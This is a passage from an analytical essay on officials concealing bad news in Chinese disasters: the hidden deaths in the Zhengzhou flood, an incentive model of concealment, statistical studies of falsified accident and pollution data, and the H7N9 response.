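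On 2 August Zhengzhou had 292 confirmed dead and 47 missing, a total of 339, according to China's State Council. The final figure is only 41 higher. Unless some of the people counted in August later turned up alive, at least 98 of the 139 hidden deaths were already in the public total when the investigation began. Officials had hidden these deaths for days or weeks and then reported them themselves.

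Concealment also does not explain the whole shortfall. When the city had reported 97 deaths, its count left out 283 of the eventual victims. At most 139 of these were concealed, so the city was reporting at least 144 late, had listed them as missing or did not yet know about them. Some deaths in a flood always take time to discover, and no one is at fault for leaving those out of an early count.

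Sixth Tone reports that the city made no effort to count the victims and "deliberately" obstructed reports of missing people to keep the total lower. Departments also submitted false numbers of missing people, according to a CNN story published by ABC 17 News. Missing people are the easiest to leave out of the count because an official can always say they may still come home, while a body needs a death certificate and a funeral.

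One township falsified a cause of death instead of a number. In the hill city of Dengfeng, floodwater ran into an aluminium works and met molten metal, causing an explosion that killed five people. Early news of the explosion mentioned no deaths. The township's party committee and government did not report truthfully how the five had died, and improperly used flood rebuilding money to compensate the families. If the township did include the five in its count, this was false reporting rather than concealment. Misreporting the cause had an obvious attraction, because five deaths in a factory explosion would have called for an accident investigation, while five more flood victims would hardly have stood out.

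### How the truth came out

Pressure from higher authorities did most to correct the death toll. The investigators found that Zhengzhou gave fuller figures only after provincial and central authorities had pressed it several times. According to a Radio France Internationale article reposted by Wenxuecity (2022), the city was still not reporting truthfully on 18 and 19 August, when a "central leading comrade", whom the article identifies as Premier Li Keqiang, visited Henan. Xie reports in *Chinese Premier Li Keqiang says officials who failed in their duties* that Li went down into the flooded metro tunnel and said the investigation must "give society an account" of what had happened.

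Residents doubted the official figures from early on because many had seen videos of the tunnel and the metro. Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood* reports that their doubts grew when the toll jumped from 99 to 302. Families of the metro victims kept asking the authorities how their relatives had died. The State Council announced its investigation on 2 August, the same day as the new figure. In Global Times' *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team to Carry Out Truthful Review* (2021), experts said a credible inquiry was crucial to answering people's questions. Public pressure probably did more to bring about the investigation than to change the death toll, which had already tripled by the time the investigation was announced.

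The investigators then took complaints and tips from the public, examined more than 90,000 documents, made over 100 site visits and questioned people on more than 450 occasions. Zhengzhou's death count became reliable only after outsiders with the power to demand records checked it.

On 21 July Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote that he trusted Henan not to hide anything. He argued that officials no longer had a motive to do so, because the risk of being caught was unbearable. After the findings came out, he called concealment a stubborn disease in some places. His original argument about incentives was reasonable, but it failed because officials in Zhengzhou judged the risk differently. No national team had ever investigated a flood in this way, so they had little reason to expect one to come and recount the dead.

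### Reporters and mourners

On 23 July, three days after the storm, the authorities sent media organisations an instruction that China Digital Times later published without naming the issuing body. Journalists were to shift their focus to recovery and "strictly adhere to authoritative information" on casualties. In practice this meant using official figures, which depended on what Zhengzhou was willing to report. Whoever wrote the instruction may not have known that the city was hiding deaths, but it stopped newspapers from publishing any count that might have exposed the concealment.

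The same instruction told the media not to take an "exaggeratedly sorrowful tone", publish unauthorised pictures of bodies or link the floods to past events. Residents mourned anyway, and a photograph in The Diplomat's *Death Toll Triples to More Than 300 in Recent China Flooding* (2021) shows flowers and other tokens at an exit of Shakoulu metro station.

Chinese journalists could still do some reporting of their own. Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language site, published passengers' accounts of the metro disaster, and its journalists returned to the rail yard nine days after the disaster. The metro company turned down more than ten requests for interviews and information.

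Foreign reporters had a harder time. On 24 July an angry crowd in Zhengzhou surrounded journalists from the Los Angeles Times and DW, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *International journalists face intense harassment, threats of violence while covering flooding* (2021). Hong Kong Free Press' *Foreign journalists harassed by Chinese citizens over Zhengzhou flooding coverage* (2021) describes how social media users attacked the BBC's Robin Brant for questioning why the metro passengers had been so vulnerable. The harassers were members of the public, and neither account establishes that officials organised them. But the authorities control what people in China read about foreign media, so the state bears some responsibility for the hostility.

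### The penalties

The most senior person punished was Xu Liyi, who had been Zhengzhou's party secretary and a member of the province's top party body. He and Mayor Hou Hong each received a serious party warning and a demotion in grade. Wu Fumin, a deputy mayor, lost his posts, and two other deputy mayors received major demerits. In all, Henan's disciplinary bodies took action against 89 public employees and detained three of them for further investigation, including Ren Ligong, the head of the city's emergency management bureau.

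The eight people arrested worked for companies, and some were responsible for designing the metro yard. Police held them on suspicion of causing serious engineering and safety accidents. Some foreign headlines wrongly said that police had arrested officials for hiding the toll. The notice on Xu lists his poor grasp of the risk, weak preparation and bad handling of the emergency. It does not mention the concealed deaths, but it also lists his responsibility for "related problems" exposed in the disaster, a phrase broad enough to include them. Ren's bureau should have produced the daily count, so his detention may have been related to the hidden deaths, but the announcement referred only to serious violations of discipline and law.

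As after Tianjin, officials could see what punishment they might face for handling a disaster badly, but not what they would face for withholding information, because nobody published a separate penalty for hiding deaths.

### Were local officials to blame?

The official investigation concluded that extreme weather caused the disaster and that city, district and county leaders in Zhengzhou made it much worse. A comparison with other cities in Henan partly supports this. Hebi averaged 589 mm of rain over the whole storm, more than Zhengzhou's 534 mm, and lost one person. Xinxiang averaged 512 mm and lost ten.

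However, this comparison makes Hebi and Xinxiang look better than they should. Both have far fewer people than Zhengzhou, and neither had 624 mm of rain in a single day at one station. The centre of the storm also moved back north on 21 July, after people across Henan had seen the pictures from Zhengzhou's metro. For officials in Hebi and Xinxiang, those pictures were a warning much harder to disbelieve than a red signal from the weather bureau. Investigators also concentrated on Zhengzhou, so the low figures elsewhere have had less scrutiny.

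On 20 July, a local weather expert said that rain this intense comes less than once in a thousand years, which gave Zhengzhou's officials an explanation that would have cleared almost everyone of blame. South China Morning Post's *As China floods, lack of public debate holds back preparation* notes that such descriptions made people suspect officials of minimising their own responsibility. The estimate is also less certain than it sounds, because the city's records began in 1951 and the forecasters had fitted a curve to 70 years of data and extended it to more than ten times that length.

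Even a much smaller storm would have overwhelmed the drains. Zhengzhou aimed to be able to absorb 199 mm of rain a day by 2030, and on 20 July more than that fell in an hour. The city had spent over 19 billion yuan on a "sponge city" programme meant to soak up rainwater, but more than half of that went on landscaping and plants. The investigators were right to criticise these local decisions, which were made over years.

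The investigators examined the levels of government above the city less closely. Henan's provincial government had a seat on the investigation team, as did the national weather administration. In their interview, the investigators credited the province with giving Zhengzhou clear instructions before the storm, but did not say how well it had checked that the city followed them. The province had also announced the low death tolls to the public. The city may have deceived the province, which did later press for better numbers. One of the more important things left unexplained is when the province began to doubt the tolls. The investigators also did not discuss the instructions to the media, and criticised news organisations only for failing to spread the weather warnings widely enough.

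They did admit that the weaknesses they found exist "to varying degrees in many parts of the country". This makes punishing one city's leaders harder to justify, since officials elsewhere might have done no better in the same storm. Caixin's opinion article *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022) likewise describes the hidden deaths as part of a systemic practice of underreporting among local authorities.

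Radio France Internationale favored a political explanation, that Xu was seen as an ally of Xi and may have felt free to ignore Li Keqiang. The only support for this is the timing, and it could not explain the 64 cases that counties and townships concealed. Officials at three levels concealed cases, and most of them had no political allies in Beijing.

### Hiding deaths and hiding risks

Zhengzhou is only weak evidence that officials who hide deaths after a disaster would also hide the danger before one. The warnings of July 2021 were public, and the leaders who ignored them did not believe in the danger, so they had no need to suppress it. Better reporting would have corrected the death toll sooner, but the trains would still have been running.

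Hiding a risk is safer for an official than hiding a death, because the dead have families who will ask questions and a risk that never turns into a disaster leaves no trace. But the flood victims were already dead when the city hid their deaths, and someone who would falsify a count might still refuse to stay silent about a risk if silence could kill people. The willingness to withhold bad news from superiors who have asked for it directly does carry over to risks. City officials withheld deaths that were certain, even after several requests, and a doubtful warning would have been easier to withhold because they could have told themselves it was probably wrong.

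Two construction changes in Zhengzhou came closest to being hidden risks, because somebody in each company involved knew about the change months or years before the rain, while the people living and travelling below did not. The people who moved the metro yard to lower ground knew they had departed from the approved plan. At the Guojiazui reservoir, road builders had blocked the spillway, the channel that lets excess water escape. On 20 July water came over the top of the dam, and 98,000 people had to leave their homes. The investigators treated both cases as breaches of building and water law, not as concealment, and there is no evidence that anyone involved understood how dangerous the changes were.

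## Why information failed in the three cases

Information failed in at least six places across the three disasters, and for different reasons.

| Information | Who held it | Where it stopped | Main cause | What exposed it | Who faced punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tianjin:** chemicals in the yard (hazard) | Ruihai and customs, in pieces | Before the fire brigades | Ignorance: nobody had put the pieces together | The explosions, then investigators | Ruihai's managers; port, customs and safety officials |
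| **Tianjin:** faults at the site (hazard) | The safety assessors | In their own report | Concealment | The explosions | The assessors, in court |
| **Wuhan, December:** unexplained pneumonia (early signal) | Hospitals, then city and provincial health officials | Before the national database | Ignorance at first, then habit or instructions | Notices leaked online | Nobody publicly for the missing entries |
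| **Wuhan, January:** a virus spreading between people (early signal) | Local doctors and officials, then Beijing | With local officials, then with national ones | Misjudgement mixed with deliberate silence | A third team of experts; later, leaked documents | Provincial and city leaders, but no national official |
| **Zhengzhou:** red rainstorm alerts (warning) | The weather bureau and city leaders | With city leaders, who did not act | Misjudgement | Nothing was secret | The party secretary, the mayor and three deputy mayors |
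| **Zhengzhou:** the dead and missing (casualty count) | Townships, counties and the city | At all three levels, mostly the city | Concealment | Pressure from above, then investigators | Nobody publicly for the count itself |

Concealment is the clear cause of only two of the six failures, the false assessment at Ruihai and the hidden deaths in Zhengzhou. Officials in Wuhan and Beijing also kept quiet on purpose in January 2020, but some of them were confused about the virus. In the other failures, the people who could have acted mostly lacked the information or did not believe it.

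In their interview in Zhengzhou Daily, the Zhengzhou investigators said they had tried to separate what nobody could have prevented from inaction, incompetence from irresponsibility, and gaps in the rules from failures to follow them. This is a sensible way to sort such failures, because they need different remedies. For instance, the investigators found that some newly appointed officials knew little about emergency management and had never faced a major disaster, and a heavier penalty for lying would not have taught them how to run a command centre.

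### A simple model of hiding bad news

Concealment is the part of the problem that incentives explain best. The earlier arithmetic about sanctions also works for other costs. Let *R* be the certain cost of reporting bad news, which might be a sanction, an angry superior or a spoiled political meeting. Let *L* be the total cost of hiding it if it comes out, which happens with probability *p*. An official who cares only about their own career hides the news whenever

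*p* × *L* < *R*.

Let *R* = 1, *L* = 8 and *p* = 0.1. Hiding the news then has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for reporting it, so the official hides it even though getting caught would be eight times worse than reporting. The official would report only if the chance of exposure were above one in eight.

| Change | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
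| None | 0.8 | 1 | Hide |
| *p* rises to 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 | Report |
| *L* rises to 12 | 1.2 | 1 | Report |
| *R* falls to 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Report |
| *L* rises to 12 and *R* to 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Hide |

A government angry about a disaster is most likely to choose the option in the last row. If it punishes both the disaster and the concealment 50% more heavily, the official's choice stays the same.

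After the Tianjin explosion, the State Council's investigators complained that the penalties for breaking the rules on dangerous chemicals were too light to deter anyone. Judging by the port law they cite, enforcement was the bigger problem. A company that earned more than 100,000 yuan by operating in a port without a licence had to give up the income and pay a fine of two to five times as much. It would lose three to six times what it had made, so breaking the law was profitable only if the chance of punishment was below a third at the lowest fine, or a sixth at the highest. Ruihai had neither licence nor approval for eleven months, and the port regulator took no action. With the chance of punishment that close to zero, doubling the fine would have made little difference.

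*R* can also change from week to week. Lv and colleagues point out that unrest is most dangerous to a local leader's career during important political events. Wuhan's health commission published no update on the outbreak during the city's annual political meetings, from 6 to 10 January 2020, which fits the model well. The case count also did not change during the provincial meetings that followed. That fits too, but the strict case criteria and the shortage of tests would have kept the numbers down anyway.

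Ending the punishment of officials for disasters would reduce *R* to zero, but it would also remove a reason for them to prevent disasters. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997), a mathematical study of how employers can get early warnings from employees, calculates how strong such an incentive must be. In the simplest version of the model, the gap in pay between a good and a bad outcome has to equal the pay that would compensate for the extra effort, divided by how much that effort raises the chance of success. If careful inspections raise the chance of a year without an accident from 80 to 90 per cent, an accident-free year must be worth ten times as much to the official as the trouble of inspecting. A government that relies on career rewards to make officials careful therefore also gives them a strong reason to hide their failures.

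### When harsher punishment backfires

Suppose the government now doubles the penalty for concealment, so that *L* = 16. An official who has just learned of a death then faces an expected loss of 1.6 for hiding it and 1 for reporting it, so the harsher law leads the official to report it.

For an official who hid a death last month, however, the new law makes confessing an even worse choice if a late confession brings the full penalty. Confessing then brings a certain penalty of 16, while staying silent carries an expected penalty of 1.6. Under the old law, the figures were 8 and 0.8.

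The new law can also lead an official who would have stayed silent to actively cover up the problem. Suppose that pressuring witnesses takes effort and risk that the official counts as a loss of 0.5, and halves the chance of exposure to 0.05. When *L* was 8, this would have reduced the expected loss by only 0.4, so it was not worth doing. With *L* at 16, the reduction is 0.8, which exceeds the 0.5. The Tianjin Chemical Design Institute may have reasoned this way when its staff altered their drawings after the explosions, since 165 deaths had made the consequences of the original mistake far more serious.

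A reduced penalty for people who correct the record would help, but it has to be set carefully. In this example, an official who covers up expects to lose 1.3, with 0.8 from possible exposure and 0.5 from the effort. The penalty for confessing must be less than 1.3, or nobody will confess, and more than 1, or officials will have no reason to report on time. Levitt and Snyder cite Kaplow and Shavell (1994), who show that the right mix of penalties can persuade companies to report their own violations.

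Zhengzhou's officials disclosed many of the hidden deaths after repeated questions from their superiors. Such questions are a sign that exposure is becoming more likely. In the model, a higher probability of exposure, *p*, leads officials to confess only if confessing reduces the penalty, so Zhengzhou's officials presumably expected gentler treatment if they reported the numbers themselves.

### False alarms

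So far the bad news has been certain. Most early warnings, including a worrying result in a test of an AI system, are not. If the danger is real with probability *q*, and hiding it can come to light only if it is real, the official stays silent whenever

*q* × *p* × *L* < *R*.

If *R* and *L* stay at 1 and 8 but the chance of exposure is one half, an official who is sure of the danger faces an expected loss of 4 from hiding it and will report it. An official who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real faces an expected loss of only 0.8 from hiding it and will say nothing, even though the public would very much want to hear about a risk of disaster that large. If superiors also impose an extra penalty of 1 for false alarms, the unsure official's expected loss from reporting rises to 1.8, which is even more reason to stay silent.

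Acting on a warning also makes it harder to judge whether the warning was right, if the action could have prevented the harm. If officials close a market and an outbreak fades, nobody can be sure that it would have spread. A mayor who evacuates a valley doesn't change the flood, so if the water never reaches the houses, the alarm was clearly false. Levitt and Snyder study this problem in a company where an employee works on a project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed, and tells the employer, who can cancel it. The employer can get honest warnings without paying extra for them, as long as the employer does nothing that changes the outcome. But once the employer cancels a project, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so the employer can no longer use the result to judge how hard the employee worked.

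The paper's solution is to treat people who give warning better than people whose projects fail without one, but not as well as people who succeed. The employer should also promise in advance to let some projects run even though they will probably lose money, because this keeps employees working hard. Such a promise would not work well for epidemics and floods, where letting a possible danger run its course can kill people. The ranking still applies, but Wuhan came close to reversing it. The police reprimanded Li Wenliang for a warning that was mostly right, while health officials who told the public there was no clear sign of person-to-person spread faced no penalty at the time.

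### What the model leaves out

Many of the people in these cases had persuaded themselves that there was little to report, unlike the official in the model, who knows the truth and calculates what to report. Yang blames part of the delay in Wuhan on the market theory. Superiors would also have preferred to hear that theory, since an outbreak confined to one market is a much smaller problem. Swaine adds that the first national experts seemed willing to follow their local colleagues' lead without investigating further.

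It is hard to tell an honest mistake from one that suits the person making it, and the Zhengzhou case shows the risk of assuming the second. The city's leaders doubted the warnings of rain even though national and provincial leaders had plainly told them to prepare for it, so a wish to please their superiors cannot explain the error.

The model also assumes that one person has the information and decides what to do with it. Political scientists call China's system "fragmented authoritarianism": one party rules, but authority is split between ministries and territories. Lv and colleagues argue that this split is why two reforms made after SARS, the direct reporting system and local control of most health emergencies, undermined each other. The law punished hiding an epidemic, but the rules for the direct reporting system set no penalty for failing to use it. A hospital manager risked their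 career by entering a case against the city's wishes, but almost nothing by telephoning the local disease-control centre instead. Yang compares the reporting system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

This theory explains Wuhan's conduct well but Beijing's much less well. Lv and colleagues describe local governments ignoring sound advice from the National Health Commission. But competition between local and central authority cannot explain why the commission itself imposed the ban on publishing and kept its alert of 14 January confidential.

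People also feel less responsible for a decision when more of them share it. Wang Guangfa, one of the national experts sent to Wuhan, said that judgement about the epidemic "was not made by individuals but by collectives", as Swaine reports. When a report needs approval from the hospital, the district, the city and the province, each person can consider their job done once they pass it up, and nobody expects to bear the whole of *L*. Lower officials may not have the authority to warn the public. At the top, the threat of *L* largely disappears, because an official whom nobody can investigate has little to fear from exposure.

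China's leaders know that subordinates filter the information that reaches them. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes two ways they get around this. They keep several rival security agencies so that no single one controls the flow of information, a point Weber takes from the political scientist Minxin Pei. They also use sensors, including about 700 million cameras, to see events without relying on officials' reports. Weber argues that the cameras will stop local officials from playing down riots and accidents to improve their chances of promotion.

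That may prove right for riots. A camera can show water entering a road tunnel, but not what is inside a sealed container or that three patients with pneumonia belong to one family. Someone still has to look inside the container, talk to the patients and record what they find honestly. Even events in plain view can still surprise the authorities. In 2024 they watched students cycle at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for weeks, yet the craze, which drew tens of thousands, shocked them.

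Weber also notes that knowing more carries a political risk for Beijing. Security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these draw anger away from the central leadership. Once Beijing can see everything, citizens may reasonably ask why it did nothing. National leaders therefore have some reason to prefer not knowing. The model doesn't account for this, because in it only the subordinate wants to hide anything.

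### How the investigations tilt the evidence

Much of the evidence against local officials comes from investigations that the central government controlled. The Tianjin team listed 172 people for prosecution, discipline or lesser measures. Only six held posts in central ministries, four at the Ministry of Transport and two at the national customs administration. The team's leader, Yang Huanning, was a deputy minister of public security when the inquiry began and ran the national work safety agency by the time it reported. The list includes no national officials from the public security ministry or the work safety agency, and the team asked the agency only to learn its lessons and improve.

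An innocent explanation is that the Ministry of Transport still had the main say over the port's police and fire service. The investigators also proposed discipline for a vice-minister of transport and a deputy head of customs, so they did not protect the central government completely. But readers cannot independently check whether the investigators examined the bodies Yang Huanning had worked for as closely.

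The Zhengzhou investigation's bias shows more in its explanation than in its list of names. The investigators ultimately attributed the leaders' complacency to a failure to absorb Xi Jinping's teachings on risk, and their first recommendation was that officials study a collection of his remarks. This explanation assumes that the guidance from the top was sound and that the people who received it were at fault. That makes it hard to ask whether pressure from above, for growth or for calm, had encouraged the behaviour the investigators criticised.

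No similar public report exists on Wuhan, which makes the three cases harder to compare. Outsiders have had to piece events together from leaks, interviews and Chinese media, and Swaine warns that state control makes the accuracy of the Chinese sources uncertain. The accused local officials have had little chance to answer in public.

The published record also leaves questions that only an official inquiry could settle. In a speech on 3 February 2020, which a party journal later printed, Xi said he had begun issuing instructions about the virus on 7 January, 13 days before the public learned that it was spreading between people. Deciding who was to blame would depend heavily on what he had been told by then and what exactly he ordered. Later in February he acknowledged "confusion and disorder" in some localities and called for weak points in the system to be fixed. Yang argues that this turned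 attention away from political causes and towards technical ones.

The central government held a national official to account for SARS, dismissing the health minister in 2003 along with the mayor of Beijing. Swaine reports these dismissals in his essay, although he writes in its summary that the government limited the blame to local officials after SARS, as it did after COVID-19. It could have held national officials to account for COVID-19 too, but apparently chose not to.

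None of this clears the local officials, because some of the evidence against them, such as doctors' accounts of being told not to report, did not come from the central government. But a theory that blames local incentives also suits the central government, so it should be tested against evidence that the central government did not select.

All three disasters were also too large to hide for long. When concealment succeeds, there is no investigation to read, so these cases cannot be used to estimate *p* realistically. Statistical studies of hidden accidents are a better source.

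## How common concealment is beyond these cases

Even when officials hide accidents successfully, false figures can leave traces in large datasets. Most statistical studies of false reporting in China look at numbers that the central government rewards officials for keeping below a limit. Researchers check whether the reported numbers fall just below the limit suspiciously often.

### Death ceilings

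In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on deaths from various kinds of accident. Local officials who exceeded a ceiling could be denied promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) that, in every category of accident, far fewer reported totals were just above the ceiling than just below it.

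If the ceiling is 100 deaths, officials who report honestly and cannot control the total exactly should report 99 about as often as 101. Many totals of 99 and few of 101 suggest that someone adjusted the count. But a province with 98 deaths by November could also close its most dangerous mines until January, which would produce the same pattern and save lives. The drop is therefore strong evidence that officials controlled the totals, but weaker evidence that they falsified them. The method also cannot detect hidden deaths in provinces far below their ceilings.

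Fisman and Wang's earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), deals more directly with hidden hazards. It found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. Connected companies had fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a death, but just as many in years with a fatal accident. Companies with such high death rates were probably not safer in the years without a death, so inspectors had either missed the hazards or left them out of their reports until somebody died. Ruihai, which had well-connected owners and passed its inspections, fits this pattern. The study relies on reported deaths, so the true gap is wider if connected companies also find it easier to hide deaths.

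The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces that tied safety regulators' promotions to safety targets. Fewer reported deaths could mean either that mines were safer or that officials hid more deaths, since the death ceilings suggest that targets tempt officials to adjust the count. Telling the two apart requires a measurement that local officials do not control, which researchers have for air pollution.

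### Blue-sky days

The central government used to grade 113 cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", on which an index of air pollution stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city could earn up to 20 points for air quality. It got all 20 if more than 85 per cent of days qualified and none if fewer than 30 per cent did. In between, it got

20 × (*p* − 0.30) / 0.55,

where *p* is the share of blue-sky days. One more blue-sky day in a year was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. An official who changed a reading from 101 to 99 gained as much as one who had actually cleaned the air.

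Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily readings for these cities from 2001 to 2010. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about three-quarters of the days that missed the mark. For each city they estimated how often readings fell immediately above the cut-off (*f*₊) and immediately below it (*f*₋), and calculated

θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋.

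If readings are reported honestly, θ should be close to zero, because nobody can control the wind well enough to hold pollution just below the cut-off. If 40 readings fell just above the cut-off and 60 just below, θ would be ln(40/60), or about −0.41.

In 61 cities, 55 per cent of those tested, the readings dropped significantly at the cut-off. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among them, but Shanghai was not. Chance alone would have produced such a drop in about six cities. Ghanem and Zhang found no similar drop for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely prevented a blue-sky day. They also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility. A false report is harder to notice on such days than on a smoggy day, when anyone can look outside and see that the official figure is wrong.

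Some cities temporarily shut factories to meet their targets. That would produce a cluster of readings somewhere below the cut-off, but it should not produce a sudden break at the cut-off itself. The 55 per cent is the share of cities with a suspicious pattern over ten years, and a flagged city may have altered only a small fraction of its readings. But the test would have missed a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

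Officials could also lower their reported pollution without inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 data for a daily average, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment. If done deliberately, this would be concealment rather than false reporting, and it would leave no false figure for an inspector to find.

### What happened when the monitors reported directly

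Before 2012, local environmental bureaus collected air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network, starting with the most polluted cities. The stations now sent hourly readings to the central government and the public at the same time, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so if reported PM10 jumped on the day a city joined, either the air had suddenly worsened or the earlier reports had been too low.

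*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the switch. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, although satellite measurements showed no change in the air. The rise was 35 per cent of the average level recorded afterwards, so the old reports had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. The increase lasted through the following year, and readings no longer clustered suspiciously at official thresholds.

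A city could have hidden a jump by joining in a season when pollution was falling, so the researchers looked separately at 84 cities that had waited for the government's deadline and found an even larger increase of 57 micrograms. They also checked that a new rule, which raised the minimum data required each day from 12 hours to 20, could not explain the result.

Of the 74 cities that could be tested individually, 33 showed a significant rise in reported pollution, and in 12 the estimated rise was more than 75 micrograms. The other 41 may also have under-reported, since a small amount of under-reporting would be hard to separate from ordinary changes in the weather. Under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities whose air was dirtier to begin with. It had no clear link to the number of officials convicted of corruption, and the characteristics of the city explained more than those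 of its leaders. This suggests that replacing a dishonest mayor would often have changed little.

Ghanem and Zhang, by contrast, found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, but the two studies measure different things. Ghanem and Zhang rank cities by how confident they are that each one moved readings across a single threshold, while Greenstone and colleagues measure how far a city's reports were below the true levels. Poor cities may have lowered their figures in general, and rich cities only when doing so benefited them, but neither study tests this.

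Automation is the best-documented remedy for false reporting in China, but officials and companies have found ways around it:

- Police in the city of Xi'an arrested five environmental officials who had, among other things, stuffed cotton yarn into monitors to filter the air. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports this, and also describes consultants who specialise in falsifying companies' emissions data.
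- Local stations in five large cities still reported less pollution than monitors at American embassies and consulates between 2015 and 2017, according to a study described in *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China*.
- *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a paper from 2025, links the automated network to manipulated earnings figures at companies. If that is right, some of the dishonesty moved from the pollution data to the accounts.

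The network also measured only what people had chosen in advance. No instrument monitored for an unknown virus in 2013, so China depended on its doctors to notice one.

### H7N9: a success with a slow start

H7N9 bird flu first appeared in people in Shanghai in February 2013. By early November it had infected 139 people in mainland China and killed 45. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, called China's response "exemplary" in WHO's *International H7N9 assessment team completes mission to China* (2013). The timeline makes the response look worse than people often suggest when they contrast it with Wuhan.

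| Step | H7N9, Shanghai | COVID-19, Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tells the local disease-control centre about a sick family | 26 February 2013 | 27 December 2019 |
| National health authorities learn of the outbreak | 24 days later | 3 days later, through leaked notices |
| Authorities tell the public | 33 days later | 4 days later |
| Time between China CDC sequencing the virus and the government publishing the genome | 2 days | 9 days |

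The H7N9 dates come mostly from the timeline in *China—WHO Joint Mission on Human Infection with Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus* (2013), a report by Chinese and international experts. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 days from the first patient to a local emergency response for H7N9 and 46 for COVID-19. That difference is too small to justify calling one response a model and the other a disaster.

Shanghai told Beijing about its patients on 22 March, the day a laboratory in the city first identified a new bird flu virus. China's annual parliamentary session fell within the preceding 24 days and ended on 17 March, but the laboratory result explains the timing without any politics. But the national system existed to catch illnesses that local laboratories could not identify. *Early response to the emergence of influenza A(H7N9) virus in humans* (Vong, O'Leary and Feng, 2014) credits that system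 with detecting the first cluster on 26 February, yet on the Joint Mission's timeline, the national health commission received a report more than three weeks later.

China responded much better once it had identified the virus. On 31 March it announced the first three cases, notified WHO and published the genomes. It trained staff in all 31 provinces by video the next day and closed Shanghai's live poultry markets from early April. By 22 April it had sent the virus itself to 13 laboratories and other recipients. In January 2020, by contrast, the national health commission banned laboratories from publishing.

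Even then officials were not completely open. Vong and colleagues report that China CDC did not publish its risk assessments, and mention an early delay in sharing details about patients. A man surnamed Wu, whose relative had been treated for the virus, said he learned the diagnosis from friends and family rather than the hospital, according to CBS News' *China praised for transparency during bird flu outbreak*. A Communist Youth League newspaper asked why confirming the outbreak had taken so long.

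On 2 April, somebody in Nanjing posted a photograph of an H7N9 diagnosis dated 30 March, for a 45-year-old woman who slaughtered chickens. Censors deleted the post. State media announced her case the next day, and TIME's *Bird-Flu Cover-Up?* assumes the leak sped up the announcement. It may have, but China CDC had to confirm the first case in each province, which could easily account for the four days between the diagnosis and the announcement.

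Most of the praise also comes from people with a stake in the matter. Six of the Joint Mission's experts were Chinese, four of them from China CDC, and the Chinese and foreign members agreed on the text. Feng Zijian of China CDC wrote the WHO article with two others, and later had to explain why the same system had been slow in Wuhan.

### Why H7N9 went better

H7N9 was a form of influenza, which China had prepared for. When a test showed a type A virus of no known subtype, laboratories knew to send it to the national influenza centre, which was already working with WHO. More than 400 laboratories belonged to a network that could use the new tests. Zhang and colleagues count 28 days from the first case to an emergency response in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was also influenza, compared with 127 days for SARS, which was unfamiliar.

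Records from China's surveillance system for unexplained pneumonia show how much reporting depends on familiarity with the disease. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013), in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, found that the system had picked up 39 of the 43 people in mainland China with confirmed H5N1, an older bird flu that it specifically tested for. Doctors rarely used it otherwise. In six hospitals, 442 patients met the criteria for reporting in one year, more than two-fifths of the number reported nationwide in about nine years. Reports rose when an outbreak was already in the news.

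This is a large reporting failure with little sign of concealment. A doctor who reported a case had to collect samples, help investigators, supply information to expert committees and move the patient to an isolation ward. Doctors then learned only whether the patient had SARS or H5N1, and 76 per cent of reported cases never got a clear diagnosis. Doctors therefore had reason not to report cases even without a political motive.

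Local filtering was common even during the H7N9 outbreak, which China handled well. In Jiangsu, the province around Nanjing, 74 per cent of the unexplained cases reported that spring turned out to be H7N9, compared with 4 per cent in Shanghai. Jiangsu's doctors were probably testing patients first and reporting mainly those who tested positive. This did little harm because a test for H7N9 existed, but the same habit is dangerous with a disease that has no test yet.

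Local officials also had less to fear from the news. Most patients with a known exposure history had been near live poultry, and investigators who followed more than 3,000 contacts found no sustained spread between people. A city could attribute the cases to poultry and close its markets. This hurt the poultry trade, but nobody had to admit that officials had let an epidemic spread. That officials had less to fear is an inference, since no source records what Shanghai's leaders thought about the risk to their careers.

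The H7N9 case therefore cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because Shanghai had them all at once. Shanghai was also lucky that H7N9 spread less easily than COVID-19. Otherwise, the 33 days before the announcement might now be as notorious as January 2020 in Wuhan.

### Undercounts outside China

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a territory of the United States, in September 2017, and for most of the following year the official death toll was 64. Puerto Rico's government then commissioned researchers at George Washington University, who compared the deaths registered up to February 2018 with the number expected in normal times. They estimated 2,975 extra deaths, and the government adopted that figure in August 2018. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018), an earlier household survey, estimated 4,645, though with a range from 793 to 8,498.

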